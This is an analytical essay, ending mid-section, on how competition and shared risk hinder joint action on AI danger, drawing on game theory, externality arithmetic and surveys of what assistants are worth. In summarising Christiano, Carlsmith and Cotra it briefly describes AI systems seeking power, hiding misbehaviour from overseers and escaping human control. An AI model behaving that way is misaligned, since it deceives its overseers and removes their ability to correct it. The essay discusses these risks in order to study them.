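# Why economic incentives to deploy AI assistants may make coordinated human responses to AI danger difficult

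## The argument in outline and the terms it needs

An AI assistant is an AI system that answers questions, gives advice or carries out tasks for a user, and the newest assistants can work for hours without supervision. Most of the benefit goes to those who use or sell assistants. The danger from more advanced AI is spread more widely. If a system escapes human control or helps somebody build a weapon, the victims will include people who neither used nor profited from it. Because of this split, and because the companies and states involved compete with one another, people may fail to act together against a danger that many of them recognise. Writers on AI safety have made versions of this argument since at least 2019, and by 2026 executives of the companies involved were making it too.

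The American bank JPMorgan Chase is an example of an AI buyer. In August 2026 its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was trying to unite large American companies around a common approach to AI risk, according to two people cited in Almazora's *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026). Banks were meanwhile working AI deeper into their daily operations. In October Dimon said that risks from AI had gone up tenfold after Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic that finds and exploits hidden flaws in software. He declined to say whether the danger is existential, according to The Business Times' *‘Legitimate concern’* (2026). A week later he warned an audience in Chicago that an autonomous assistant with access to a customer's account might not act properly on the customer's behalf. He said that nobody can stop AI and that businesses must "manage the hell out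 of it", according to Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan CEO Jamie Dimon predicts shorter workweeks, higher incomes*. By November he was comparing the use of frontier AI for cyber defence with buying fire extinguishers from arsonists, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan CEO Links Frontier AI Use to Higher Cyber-Defense Costs*.

Some buyers deploy AI because their rivals do, though Dimon did not give that reason for his bank. ITPro's *AI adoption projects keep failing* (2026) reported on a survey of firms in four English-speaking countries by the software company Orgvue, in which 57% said they had deployed AI mainly because their competitors had, and 83% planned to spend more this year. In a survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), 94% of chief executives said they would maintain or increase their AI investment even if it did not pay off within a year, and Western executives were more likely than others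 to cite pressure or a fear of falling behind. Orgvue and BCG both sell to the people they surveyed. Anna Tavis, who teaches human capital management at New York University, told Dunham (2026), in *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*, that no company wants to freeze AI deployment on its own, because doing so is "basically surrender", and that only a government can regulate everyone at once.

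Companies may overestimate what they would lose by holding back, since 78% of organisations in the Orgvue survey had seen AI projects fail or stall at the pilot stage. But they act on the loss they expect, and under that pressure some override their own caution. Almost half of American AI leaders told the accounting firm Ernst & Young that their organisation had bypassed its AI governance process for urgent deployments. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* reports this finding alongside the debate among developers.

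### The argument step by step

Stated generally, so that it covers developers and states as well as employers, the argument runs:

1. AI assistants are valuable to each person, company and state that uses them, and to each company that sells them.
2. The danger from advanced AI falls on everyone, so whoever decides to build, sell or use an assistant bears only a small part of the possible harm.
3. Whoever holds back alone loses money, customers or power to rivals, and barely reduces the danger, because the rivals carry on.
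4. An adequate response therefore has to be a joint one, in which companies, states or both hold back together.
5. They will hold back together only if enough of them agree that the danger is real, and if each believes that the others agree.
6. That agreement may come too late, after AI has passed the danger threshold: the level of capability or deployment beyond which a catastrophe becomes likely.

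The argument's conclusion is that if advanced AI is dangerous, even well-informed and well-meaning companies may fail to avoid the danger. The argument does not show that advanced AI is dangerous.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that slowing down alone harms the developer and does almost nothing to reduce the danger. If a developer could slow down without much harm to itself, or could make the world much safer by doing so, nobody would need an agreement. Many people inside the companies believe that neither is possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 saying that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single laboratory from slowing down. Choe's *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*, written for the Associated Press, reported that Joe Benton resigned from a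 safety team at Anthropic in September. Benton wrote that safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race": if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they risk taking part in enormous harm. These statements are good evidence of what insiders think but weaker evidence that they are right, since the belief is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop.

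The danger can take several forms. People may lose control of AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. Someone may misuse a system that remains under human control to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon. Or people may lose influence gradually, as companies, armies and governments hand over one decision after another until nobody can steer the result. It is harder to agree about this gradual loss than about a cyberattack, because it may have no clear victim or date.

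"Holding back" also covers different acts. A developer can slow development by training more capable models later or less quickly. It can withhold a finished product, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it disclosed what Mythos could do without releasing it. Or it can withdraw a product from customers who have arranged their work around it. Tavis gives an equivalent for employers, which is cancelling contracts with suppliers. A model withheld from the public may still be used inside the company that built it, which also counts as deployment. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its own code. People who call for a slowdown often don't specify which of these acts they mean. Emilie Schario, a vice-president at the software company Anaconda, told IT Brew that she could not say whether a slowdown meant an end to new models or more regulation, and doubted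 that people agreed on the word's meaning.

### Terms from economics and game theory

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people other than the one who makes it. Carbon emissions are the standard example, since the driver benefits from a journey but the warming it contributes to affects the whole world. When many people face such choices, they can create a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had acted jointly.

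Game theorists distinguish two versions of the coordination problem. Suppose two developers can each race, developing capabilities as fast as possible, or pace, holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. In the first version, the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, because racing captures the market if the rival paces and avoids forfeiting it if the rival races. Both therefore race, although each would prefer that both pace. A promise to pace does not help much, because each gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs inspection and penalties.

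In an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, each developer prefers to pace itself if the other does too, and races only because it fears being left behind. Once both trust an agreement to pace themselves, neither has a reason to break it. That trust is hard to reach because mutual racing is also stable, since neither developer wants to be the first to stop.

Journalists and executives tend to use "prisoner's dilemma" for assurance games as well. Axios described the developers' dilemma as one in which everyone may be safer slowing down together, but any laboratory or country that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits either game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that was sure every rival had stopped would keep going to pull ahead, whereas in an assurance game it would stop too. Public statements cannot show which game a developer is in, because a company has reason to say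 it would stop in either case.

The outcome of an assurance game depends heavily on common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. If two chief executives are both privately alarmed but each thinks the other is not, both will race. A public event can change this if each sees that the other has seen it, whereas a confidential report to each of them would not.

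This explains the interest in warning shots, which are harmful or alarming events that reveal a larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. The term excludes accidents that people can explain away as one-offs, because they don't reveal the larger danger, and catastrophes, because they leave no time to prevent it.

### Early statements of the argument

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) already contains much of the argument. Christiano is a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In the essay's first scenario, which involves no revolt, companies and governments use machine learning to pursue what they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, and the measures drift away from what people wanted. People do get richer for a while, so educated opinion stays divided over whether anything is wrong. Some states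 slow their use of AI and "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". Christiano thought there might be no moment when a consensus recognises the failure.

In the essay's second scenario, AI systems seek influence for themselves. People broadly understand the risk but cannot say how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so a response may have to wait for a clear warning shot. But Christiano added that if engineers are good at catching small failures early, the medium-sized ones that might have alarmed everybody may never happen.

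In 2021 Christiano turned the idea into a story. Factories, investment funds and armies come to run on AI systems that no human can follow. People are frightened, and for some time they could still shut the systems down, but no country can do that alone without becoming militarily irrelevant. Governments regulate and sign treaties, but they strongly prefer measures that don't make them less competitive. Engineers fix each failure they see, until only failures that the monitoring cannot detect remain. The society in the story loses control of its AI systems even though Christiano made it more competent than he expected the real one to be.

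Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022; first version 2021) examines why anyone would deploy a system that will end up seeking power against its makers' wishes. Part of Carlsmith's answer is that deployment creates an externality. The developer gets the profit, but most of the risk falls on society, and a single release may add little risk even when many releases together add up to a catastrophe. Competition makes this worse. A developer that would have spent longer on safety cuts the work short to keep its place, which pressures its rivals to do the same, and their cuts then push the first developer to cut further.

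Carlsmith put most emphasis on usefulness, and illustrated it with a thought experiment. Scientists engineer chimpanzees far cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment, but would take power for themselves given the chance. During a pandemic, or when a billion dollars is at stake, somebody will use them, and anyone who refuses will lose to competitors who use them. On this account, the systems to worry about are the ones that do well in testing, because nobody will buy a system that visibly misbehaves.

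Carlsmith also doubted that warning shots, meaning cases where people notice and correct power-seeking by weaker systems, would be enough. Developers can recognise a problem without solving it. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it only to avoid the lies that people would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what their overseers will catch, so the visible misbehaviour could fade while its cause remained. And some developers would continue despite knowing about the problem, because they judged the risk to be lower or were willing to accept more of it. Carlsmith compared this with climate change. The first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a problem decades later. Carlsmith conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because harm from AI could be quicker and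 easier to trace to its source.

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (July 2022), Ajeya Cotra imagined a company that trains the most powerful model it can and takes only the obvious precautions. Cotra made this "racing forward" assumption to see what would follow, without claiming that companies would behave that way. Cotra reported that many safety researchers hoped laboratories would instead advance until they reached a dangerous zone, then pause. Cotra was much less optimistic and expected that somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race ahead and that everyone else would feel pressure to get there first. Cotra thought worldwide coordination was possible, but only with a lot of preparation, and much more likely if people already agreed about the risk.

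Cotra's essay also explains why companies taking ordinary commercial care might miss the danger. To sell a model, a company has to stop it from insulting customers or deleting their code, but it can do that without addressing the possibility that the model behaves well only while people are in control. Katja Grace argued in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) that even knowing about an extinction risk would not reliably remove the incentive to deploy.

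### The main opposing view

Carlsmith takes seriously the objection that developers, who live in the same world as everyone else, will stop when the danger is plain. If engineers could not build aeroplanes that stay in the air, people would stop flying. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Drug companies compete fiercely to be first, yet safety in that industry has not collapsed, possibly because regulation, liability and the market keep standards up. Carlsmith also quotes Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should see AI systems failing in strange ways well before the failures become catastrophic, and presumably will not carry on regardless.

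Two executives took positions of this kind in September 2026, when other AI leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and liability already give each laboratory enough reason to train its models safely, and that each can act on its own. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips developers use to train AI, said there was zero chance of the world ending in 2030 and wanted existing liability law applied before any new rules, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026).

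If Zuckerberg is right, no joint response is needed, because self-interest would be enough to make each company prevent harm. His position is most convincing for harms that leave a victim able to sue and a company able to pay, and least convincing for a catastrophe that leaves neither. Garfinkel's objection is more fundamental, because he accepts the danger and denies only that people will recognise it late. Whether he is right depends on how openly AI systems misbehave while they are still weak, and on how much risk a developer will tolerate once it has seen them do so. Carlsmith expected that in a bad enough race, or for a large enough prize, some developers would knowingly accept a real though probably not overwhelming chance of their own deaths.

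## Why a danger shared by everyone weighs little in each person's choice

People can recognise a danger in time and still keep adding to it. In a 2022 argument for AI Impacts, Katja Grace considered buyers and developers who already believe that advanced AI threatens humanity and who want humanity to survive. Grace expected many of them to deploy systems they thought dangerous, partly because most of the loss would fall on other people, and partly because each would expect somebody else to go ahead anyway.

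In Grace's first example, someone who needs legal work can pay a human lawyer $10,000 or an AI lawyer $100. The client thinks the AI lawyer has bad motives and that humanity is slowly losing power as resources move to systems like it. The client cares about this, but one purchase adds very little to the problem, and they won't pay thousands of dollars to avoid so little harm.

In Grace's second example, a developer must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call the project off. The developer believes that models will become an existential threat at some unknown size, and sees a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. Calling off the project would badly damage the developer's career. The developer values the future of humanity a lot, but not ten times more than that career. Even at ten times, a 1% chance of losing humanity's future would matter only as much as losing a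 tenth of the career, so the developer goes ahead if stopping would do more damage than that.

The danger weighs even less in a person's choice if they believe others will use dangerous systems anyway. Suppose many people decide independently whether to use such systems, and all of them think the systems will be used enough to destroy humanity in the long run. Then even someone who would have refused if the decision were theirs alone has a reason to use them.

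Grace thought such choices would be common in a world where advanced AI is dangerous. The disaster may come decades after the decisions that cause it, and people usually care less about future strangers than about themselves today. Many people say they don't care about humanity's long-run existence for its own sake. A dangerous system may also be very good at doing what its users want for now. Grace imagined one that mines coal aggressively. This would suit the mining company at first, but if the system later gained enough control to mine destructively, it would harm everyone, including the company's own people.

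### The private test and the social test

Two inequalities show how far one person's interest can part from everyone's. Let B be the benefit of using an AI system once, p the chance of disaster which that use adds, L the value of what one person would lose in the disaster, and N the number of people exposed to it. Let c be the chance that abstaining would change the outcome, which is low if somebody else would do the same thing anyway. A self-interested person goes ahead if

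B > c·p·L

but the use is worthwhile for everyone taken together only if

B > p·N·L.

The second test is for deciding whether uses of this kind should happen at all. It leaves out c because a rule that stopped these uses would also stop the replacements.

In the lawyer example, B is the $9,900 the client saves. L can be set at $10 million, roughly the value American agencies put on a life when they set safety rules, according to the Stanford economist Charles Jones in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). Suppose each purchase adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all 8 billion people. The client's expected loss is then at most a thousandth of a cent, while the expected loss to everyone together is $80,000, about eight times the saving.

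A billion such purchases add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of extinction. For each person alive, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million is an expected loss of $10,000. So a billion clients who each saved $9,900 end up $100 worse off, and the other seven billion people lose the full $10,000 each. Yet hiring the human lawyer would have reduced a client's own expected loss by at most a thousandth of a cent.

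The one-in-a-trillion figure is invented, but the purchase passes the private test and fails the social test at any added risk between about one in eight trillion and one in a thousand. The value of L is more open to dispute, since $10 million is an American figure. At a one-in-a-trillion risk, the purchase would also pass the social test if the average life worldwide were valued at less than about $1.2 million. Counting people not yet born, whom the calculation leaves out, would make that test harder to pass.

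The chance c probably matters more to developers than to clients. A client who hires a human lawyer gives nobody else a new reason to buy AI legal work, so c is close to one. Clients buy the AI work anyway because the harm to each of them is tiny, whatever others do. If a developer withholds a model, a rival may soon serve the same customers with a similar one, and c could then be close to zero. Even perfect altruism may not help then. Someone who counted every other person's loss as their own, but could decide only for themselves, would compare B with c·p·N·L. If c is one in ten, the $80,000 in the example shrinks to $8,000, which is less than the saving.

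People may care a great deal about the danger even though it hardly affects any of their individual choices. Jones calculated that, if a life is valued at $10 million, an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled, a purely selfish population would do well to spend at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the risk from AI. But no individual can buy that reduction alone, and companies have little reason to supply it because, as *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, their decisions about release and scaling don't account for the cost of catastrophic risk. Jones concluded that the laboratories' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that another arrangement could make some people better off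 without making anyone worse off.

### When accepting the risk is a deliberate choice

A society could also press on without this kind of failure, by adding up everyone's gains and losses and deciding that the gamble was worth taking. Jones (2023) calculated how large that gamble might be in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, society chooses how many years to run an advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones made up the 1% for illustration and picked the 10% as a generous estimate of AI's effect on growth. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing it therefore costs about 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gained, so society should start. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises relative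 to their consumption. Once it reaches ten times their annual consumption, the cost of another year of AI equals the gain, and society should stop. If the annual risk were 2%, the cost would be 12% from the beginning, and society should never switch the AI on.

The stopping point depends on the curvature of utility, which is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists often measure curvature with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When it equals 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of a year of life then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. When the coefficient is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57%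 and a total extinction risk of 4%.

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time risk when society adopts AI. It assumes that without AI, the economy grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that society should accept in return for different benefits.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth, and lives twice as long |
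|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth hardly changes the risk people would accept, because their utility is already fairly close to its maximum. Longer lives change it a great deal, because a cure for cancer lowers the chance of dying and can directly offset the added chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, whereas extra consumption adds less and less utility. A well-informed society that expected AI to double human lifespans might therefore accept a one-in-four chance of extinction without reasoning badly.

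In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) arrives at a much higher number by counting years of life for people now alive. He compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People today have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. This figure depends heavily on that medical success. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three. The figure also assumes that the alternative is never launching. When Bostrom assumed that safety work during a delay could reduce the danger, waiting was better in many cases, though usually for less than ten years.

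Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations, and including them can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's model, giving the distant future almost full weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero if AI does nothing for health, but above 90% if AI lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too.

These calculations all assume a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's interests. N drops out of Jones's models because each of the N people both gets richer and bears the risk, whereas in the lawyer example one person gets the benefit and 8 billion share the loss. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a few people with exceptionally little aversion to risk, including the risk of extinction, may decide whether to deploy the most advanced systems. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors who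 value their own survival should still be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

One way to tell a deliberate gamble from a collective failure is to ask whether people would accept a binding agreement for everyone to hold back. A society that had weighed the gamble and wanted it would refuse, but the billion clients of AI lawyers would accept because each would come out $100 ahead. In practice, people would answer differently even if they all agreed about the size of the risk. Jones notes that people on low incomes have more to gain from extra consumption and would be more willing than the rich to gamble for it.

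### Where the private test describes people badly

Carlsmith considered the objection that developers will be careful because they live in the same world as everyone else. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at Berkeley, made the same argument in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He doubted that competition would make developers much less careful, because an AI disaster would also hurt whoever caused it, whereas in a nuclear standoff each side threatens to hurt the other.

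Shah's point is strong when the decision-maker is one of a handful of developers. Such a developer's choice might add a whole percentage point of risk, as in Grace's second example, and at $10 million a life that is a private cost of $100,000 for each person in the company. Somebody who is wealthy and expects to live for decades might put it much higher. But the developer still leaves out everyone else's loss, which at the same valuation comes to about $800 trillion. And the $100,000 counts in full only if abstaining would prevent the disaster. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the extreme case, in which a rival is already racing and a catastrophe would ruin leader and follower alike. The catastrophe then cancels out of the decision whether to go first, so the prospect of a larger one would not deter anyone.

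Tan's result depends on a developer being sure that its rival will press on, and on the winner's prize being worth having. Grace (2026) questions whether developers are right to assume this. *AI as a Trojan horse race* describes enemy cities racing to be the first to drag a wooden horse through their own gates, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. The fact that other cities are racing doesn't show that racing is good for any of them. Developers who have misjudged their own interest need better information and may not need a treaty.

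A second exception is danger that falls mainly on the person who takes the risk. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that people around the world eat almost no sand, without any agreement to avoid it, because eating sand is bad for the person who does it and nearly everyone knows that. If building or using a certain AI system were clearly bad for whoever did it, accurate information might be enough to stop people without an agreement.

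The Covid-19 pandemic shows that self-interest can change people's behavior a great deal when the harm is personal. Americans cut back their activity so sharply that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP, in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, by Jones's reckoning. Legal orders account for only a modest part of the change in consumer behavior. But people did not take full account of the harm to others. *Covid-19 Infection Externalities* (Bethune and Korinek, 2020) used a model of the American epidemic to estimate that people would perceive the cost of one more infection as about $80,000, while the full cost, including the people infected in turn, was about $286,000. Individuals therefore considered a little over a quarter of the harm, which is far too little for an efficient response but vastly more than the one part in 8 billion that the client of the AI lawyer considers.

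The comparison with Covid is too optimistic about AI in one respect, however. People who stayed at home in 2020 made themselves safer, but someone who refuses to use an AI assistant faces almost exactly the same risk of catastrophe as before, even if the catastrophe is only a year away. Self-interest does little to restrain people unless they can escape the danger by holding back. A user may be able to avoid losses by not using an assistant that would empty their bank account, and a developer may be able to prevent a catastrophe by not launching the one system that would kill everybody, but an ordinary customer can't escape that catastrophe by refusing to buy products that help pay for such a system.

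People also follow norms, and someone who refuses on principle never runs the private test. Grace's essay mentions Victorian clothes, which many people find more attractive than modern ones but almost nobody wears in the street, because it would be odd. A norm can spread even to people who don't believe in it, if believers shame those who ignore it. In the private test, a norm adds a social penalty for breaking it. For the lawyer's client, that penalty would have to be worth about $9,900 to change the decision, since the danger itself adds almost nothing.

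In early 2026, some ChatGPT users tried to create such a norm after its maker, OpenAI, took a contract with the Pentagon. The campaign group QuitGPT said that more than 2.5 million people had cancelled their subscriptions, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott, according to Fox 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had been users who left for good, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. During the boycott, Anthropic's assistant Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

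The boycott suggests that some people will act on principle when they can easily download a good substitute. People who follow a norm of that kind can punish a particular company, and could in time reward more careful ones. A norm against using powerful assistants at all would require people to give up most of B. It would also be hard to enforce because, unlike the wearing of a Victorian coat, the use of an assistant to draft a client's contract isn't visible to other people.

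## What AI assistants are worth and what happens when one is withdrawn

Refusing the AI lawyer in Grace's example would have cost the client $9,900 on one piece of work. Most real users have much less at stake. In March 2026, American users wanted $124.50 on average to go without every AI tool for a month, and half would have done it for about $11 or less. A minority of heavy users would lose far more, and so would companies that have signed contracts expecting AI to keep improving.

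### What users would lose

The survey figures come from Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues' *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026). Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis are economists who study free and low-priced online goods. Sales figures understate the value of these goods, so they estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for a product and its actual price. Someone who would pay $30 a month for an assistant that costs $20 has a surplus of $10. That person should be willing to accept $10 to give up the assistant, since they would also save the $20.

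The team asked 1,908 users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in return for money. Each person saw a single offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500, and answered yes or no. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers, giving the share of users who would keep their access at each price. The median value is the price at which that share is 50%, and the average is the area under the curve up to $500. The total for the United States follows from the average:

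$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year.

A similar survey in July 2025 had given a figure of $116 billion. By July 2026 the figure was $183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, an update on the project's website. The average user valued the tools slightly less than in March, so the latest growth came from new users.

AI companies collect only a small part of this value. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion for 2024, a year in which four leading companies earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States, according to their article, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The public's loss from a halt would therefore be much larger than the companies' lost sales.

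That loss would be very uneven, because the average valuation is about 11 times the median. About 12% of respondents turned down even $500, and the median regular user valued the tools at about $37 a month more than the median infrequent user. A government that took assistants away would meet fierce opposition from people who use them all day, and perhaps only mild annoyance from most others.

The estimate could be too high, because the respondents were answering a hypothetical question and people who take online surveys may be keener on AI than most. It could also be too low, because the $500 cap lowers the average and going without AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as going without it for a month. The estimate leaves out companies' profits and any harm that AI does to other people.

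Even so, it gives a rough idea of how large a danger would justify a halt. Suppose users value their own lives at $10 million, the figure Jones used. The average user should accept a year without AI if it lowered their chance of dying by more than about one in 6,700. For the median user, the threshold is about one in 73,000. Both are far below the 1% risk in Jones's example. If a year's halt removed a risk of that size, the loss to consumers would be a poor reason to reject it, even if the survey understated that loss tenfold.

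### What companies earn and what investors expect

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, compared with about 950 a year earlier. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August, according to a news report reposted on the Link mailing list, *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026). Anthropic said in its filing that customer demand consistently exceeded the computing capacity available, according to ANI's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

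The gains to the companies that buy AI are harder to find. About a quarter of American businesses use it, according to US Census Bureau figures reported in December 2026, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. But *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown. Some firms may be using AI badly. Others may be passing their savings on to customers because their rivals have the same tools, in which case AI is valuable even though it does not raise profits.

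Many buyers also manage without the best model. In August, Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model for general use, accounted for only 11% of the company's revenue from business customers, far less than the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. Gizmodo reported this from data that the financial technology company Ramp collected on 70,000 businesses. Even if these modest gains mean that companies would lose little by holding back, chief executives may be no readier to stop. Most of those in BCG's survey intended to keep investing whether or not AI paid off within a year.

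Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). That was about 21 times its annualized second-quarter revenue, a price that makes sense only if they expect the company to grow enormously.

Anthropic has made commitments that depend on the same growth. It has agreed to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, about $70 billion falls due within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. About $447.5 billion falls due before December 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing now, its sales could not cover those commitments, even if it had no other costs. Larger companies have made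 similar commitments. By Bloomberg's count in October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and what goes into them.

Who would oppose a halt depends on whether it threatens the value users already get from assistants or the value investors expect. If developers stopped training more capable models but kept selling the present ones, users would keep nearly all of the $183 billion a year. Most of the loss would fall on shareholders, employees who own shares, and suppliers who were counting on the next round of orders. They are far fewer than the users, but each has much more at stake, and they are better placed to lobby. Withdrawing existing assistants would anger both groups.

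A pause that bound every developer might cost investors less than they fear. No company would have to buy computing capacity just to keep up with the others, so profits on existing models could rise. But the pause would not cancel contracts already signed, and a company with commitments like Anthropic's would still have to pay for them.

### How dependence grows

A company that has just bought an assistant can easily return to its old way of working. Going back is harder once the company has redesigned its work around the assistant, left jobs unfilled because the assistant does part of the work, and signed contracts that assume the faster pace. By then, removing the assistant would leave the company worse off than if it had never bought one, at least until it had hired and trained more people.

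Anthropic's accounts suggest that its customers are becoming more dependent on its products. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, which means customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. More than half of its larger customers used both Anthropic's platform for building software and at least one of Anthropic's applications, up from around 30% nine months before. Anthropic also depends on Claude, which wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

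Most individual users are less dependent than that. Respondents to the March survey said AI supported an average of about 20% of their work, with a median of 10%. About one in eight said it supported more than half.

People also tend to ask for more money to give up something they have than they would have paid to get it, so a developer disappoints people less by withholding a new model than by taking away one they already use. In December 2024, the median American user in a smaller survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues wanted $0.52 to go without AI for a month. By March 2026, the median was more than 20 times as high. Better products probably explain part of that rise, and habit may explain some of the rest.

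This growth is a problem for anyone who hopes to wait for stronger evidence of danger before acting. The evidence may well improve as AI systems become more capable, but stopping them also becomes more expensive. A warning that would have been enough to halt a product with few users may not be enough once hospitals and banks depend on it.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 because it judged that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model. The service returned in late April after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. Because the block was sudden and covered only one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries where ChatGPT was still available.

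Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied how more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy, Austria and France used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They measured how activity changed in Italy after the block and subtracted the change in the other two countries. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by about half. The effect lasted two working days, and broader measures of activity did not change significantly. Use of tools for getting round internet restrictions also rose in Italy, and the drop may simply reflect the time programmers spent setting those tools up.

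*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the headline result with a study of more than 36,000 GitHub users over the four working days before and after ChatGPT was blocked. Experienced programmers produced about as much as before, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT. In 2023, ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code, and beginners may have wasted time on errors they could not spot.

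In a longer study, *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the four weeks of the block. Losing ChatGPT lowered programmers' output by 6.4%, and beginners benefited most from having it. Software projects take weeks, so the shorter study's four days may have been too few to show the damage, but that doesn't fully explain why the two studies disagree about beginners. Together, they suggest that the block did some harm and that many programmers barely noticed it.

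Bonabi and colleagues also found that programmers took up new programming languages 8.4% less without ChatGPT. This counts against the fear that assistants only erode people's skills. But assistants can also make people dependent, since someone who can work in a language only with an assistant's help would lose that ability if assistants were halted.

Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI fell by about 9% relative to less exposed ones during the block. A 6.4% loss of output for four weeks is about half a percent of a year's output, and most employees of those companies were not programmers. If the estimate is right, investors must have been worried about more than a month without ChatGPT, perhaps that Italy would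 restrict AI for years.

ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023 and could not carry out long tasks alone, so the studies provide little evidence about what a programmer would lose today.

### OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o in 2025

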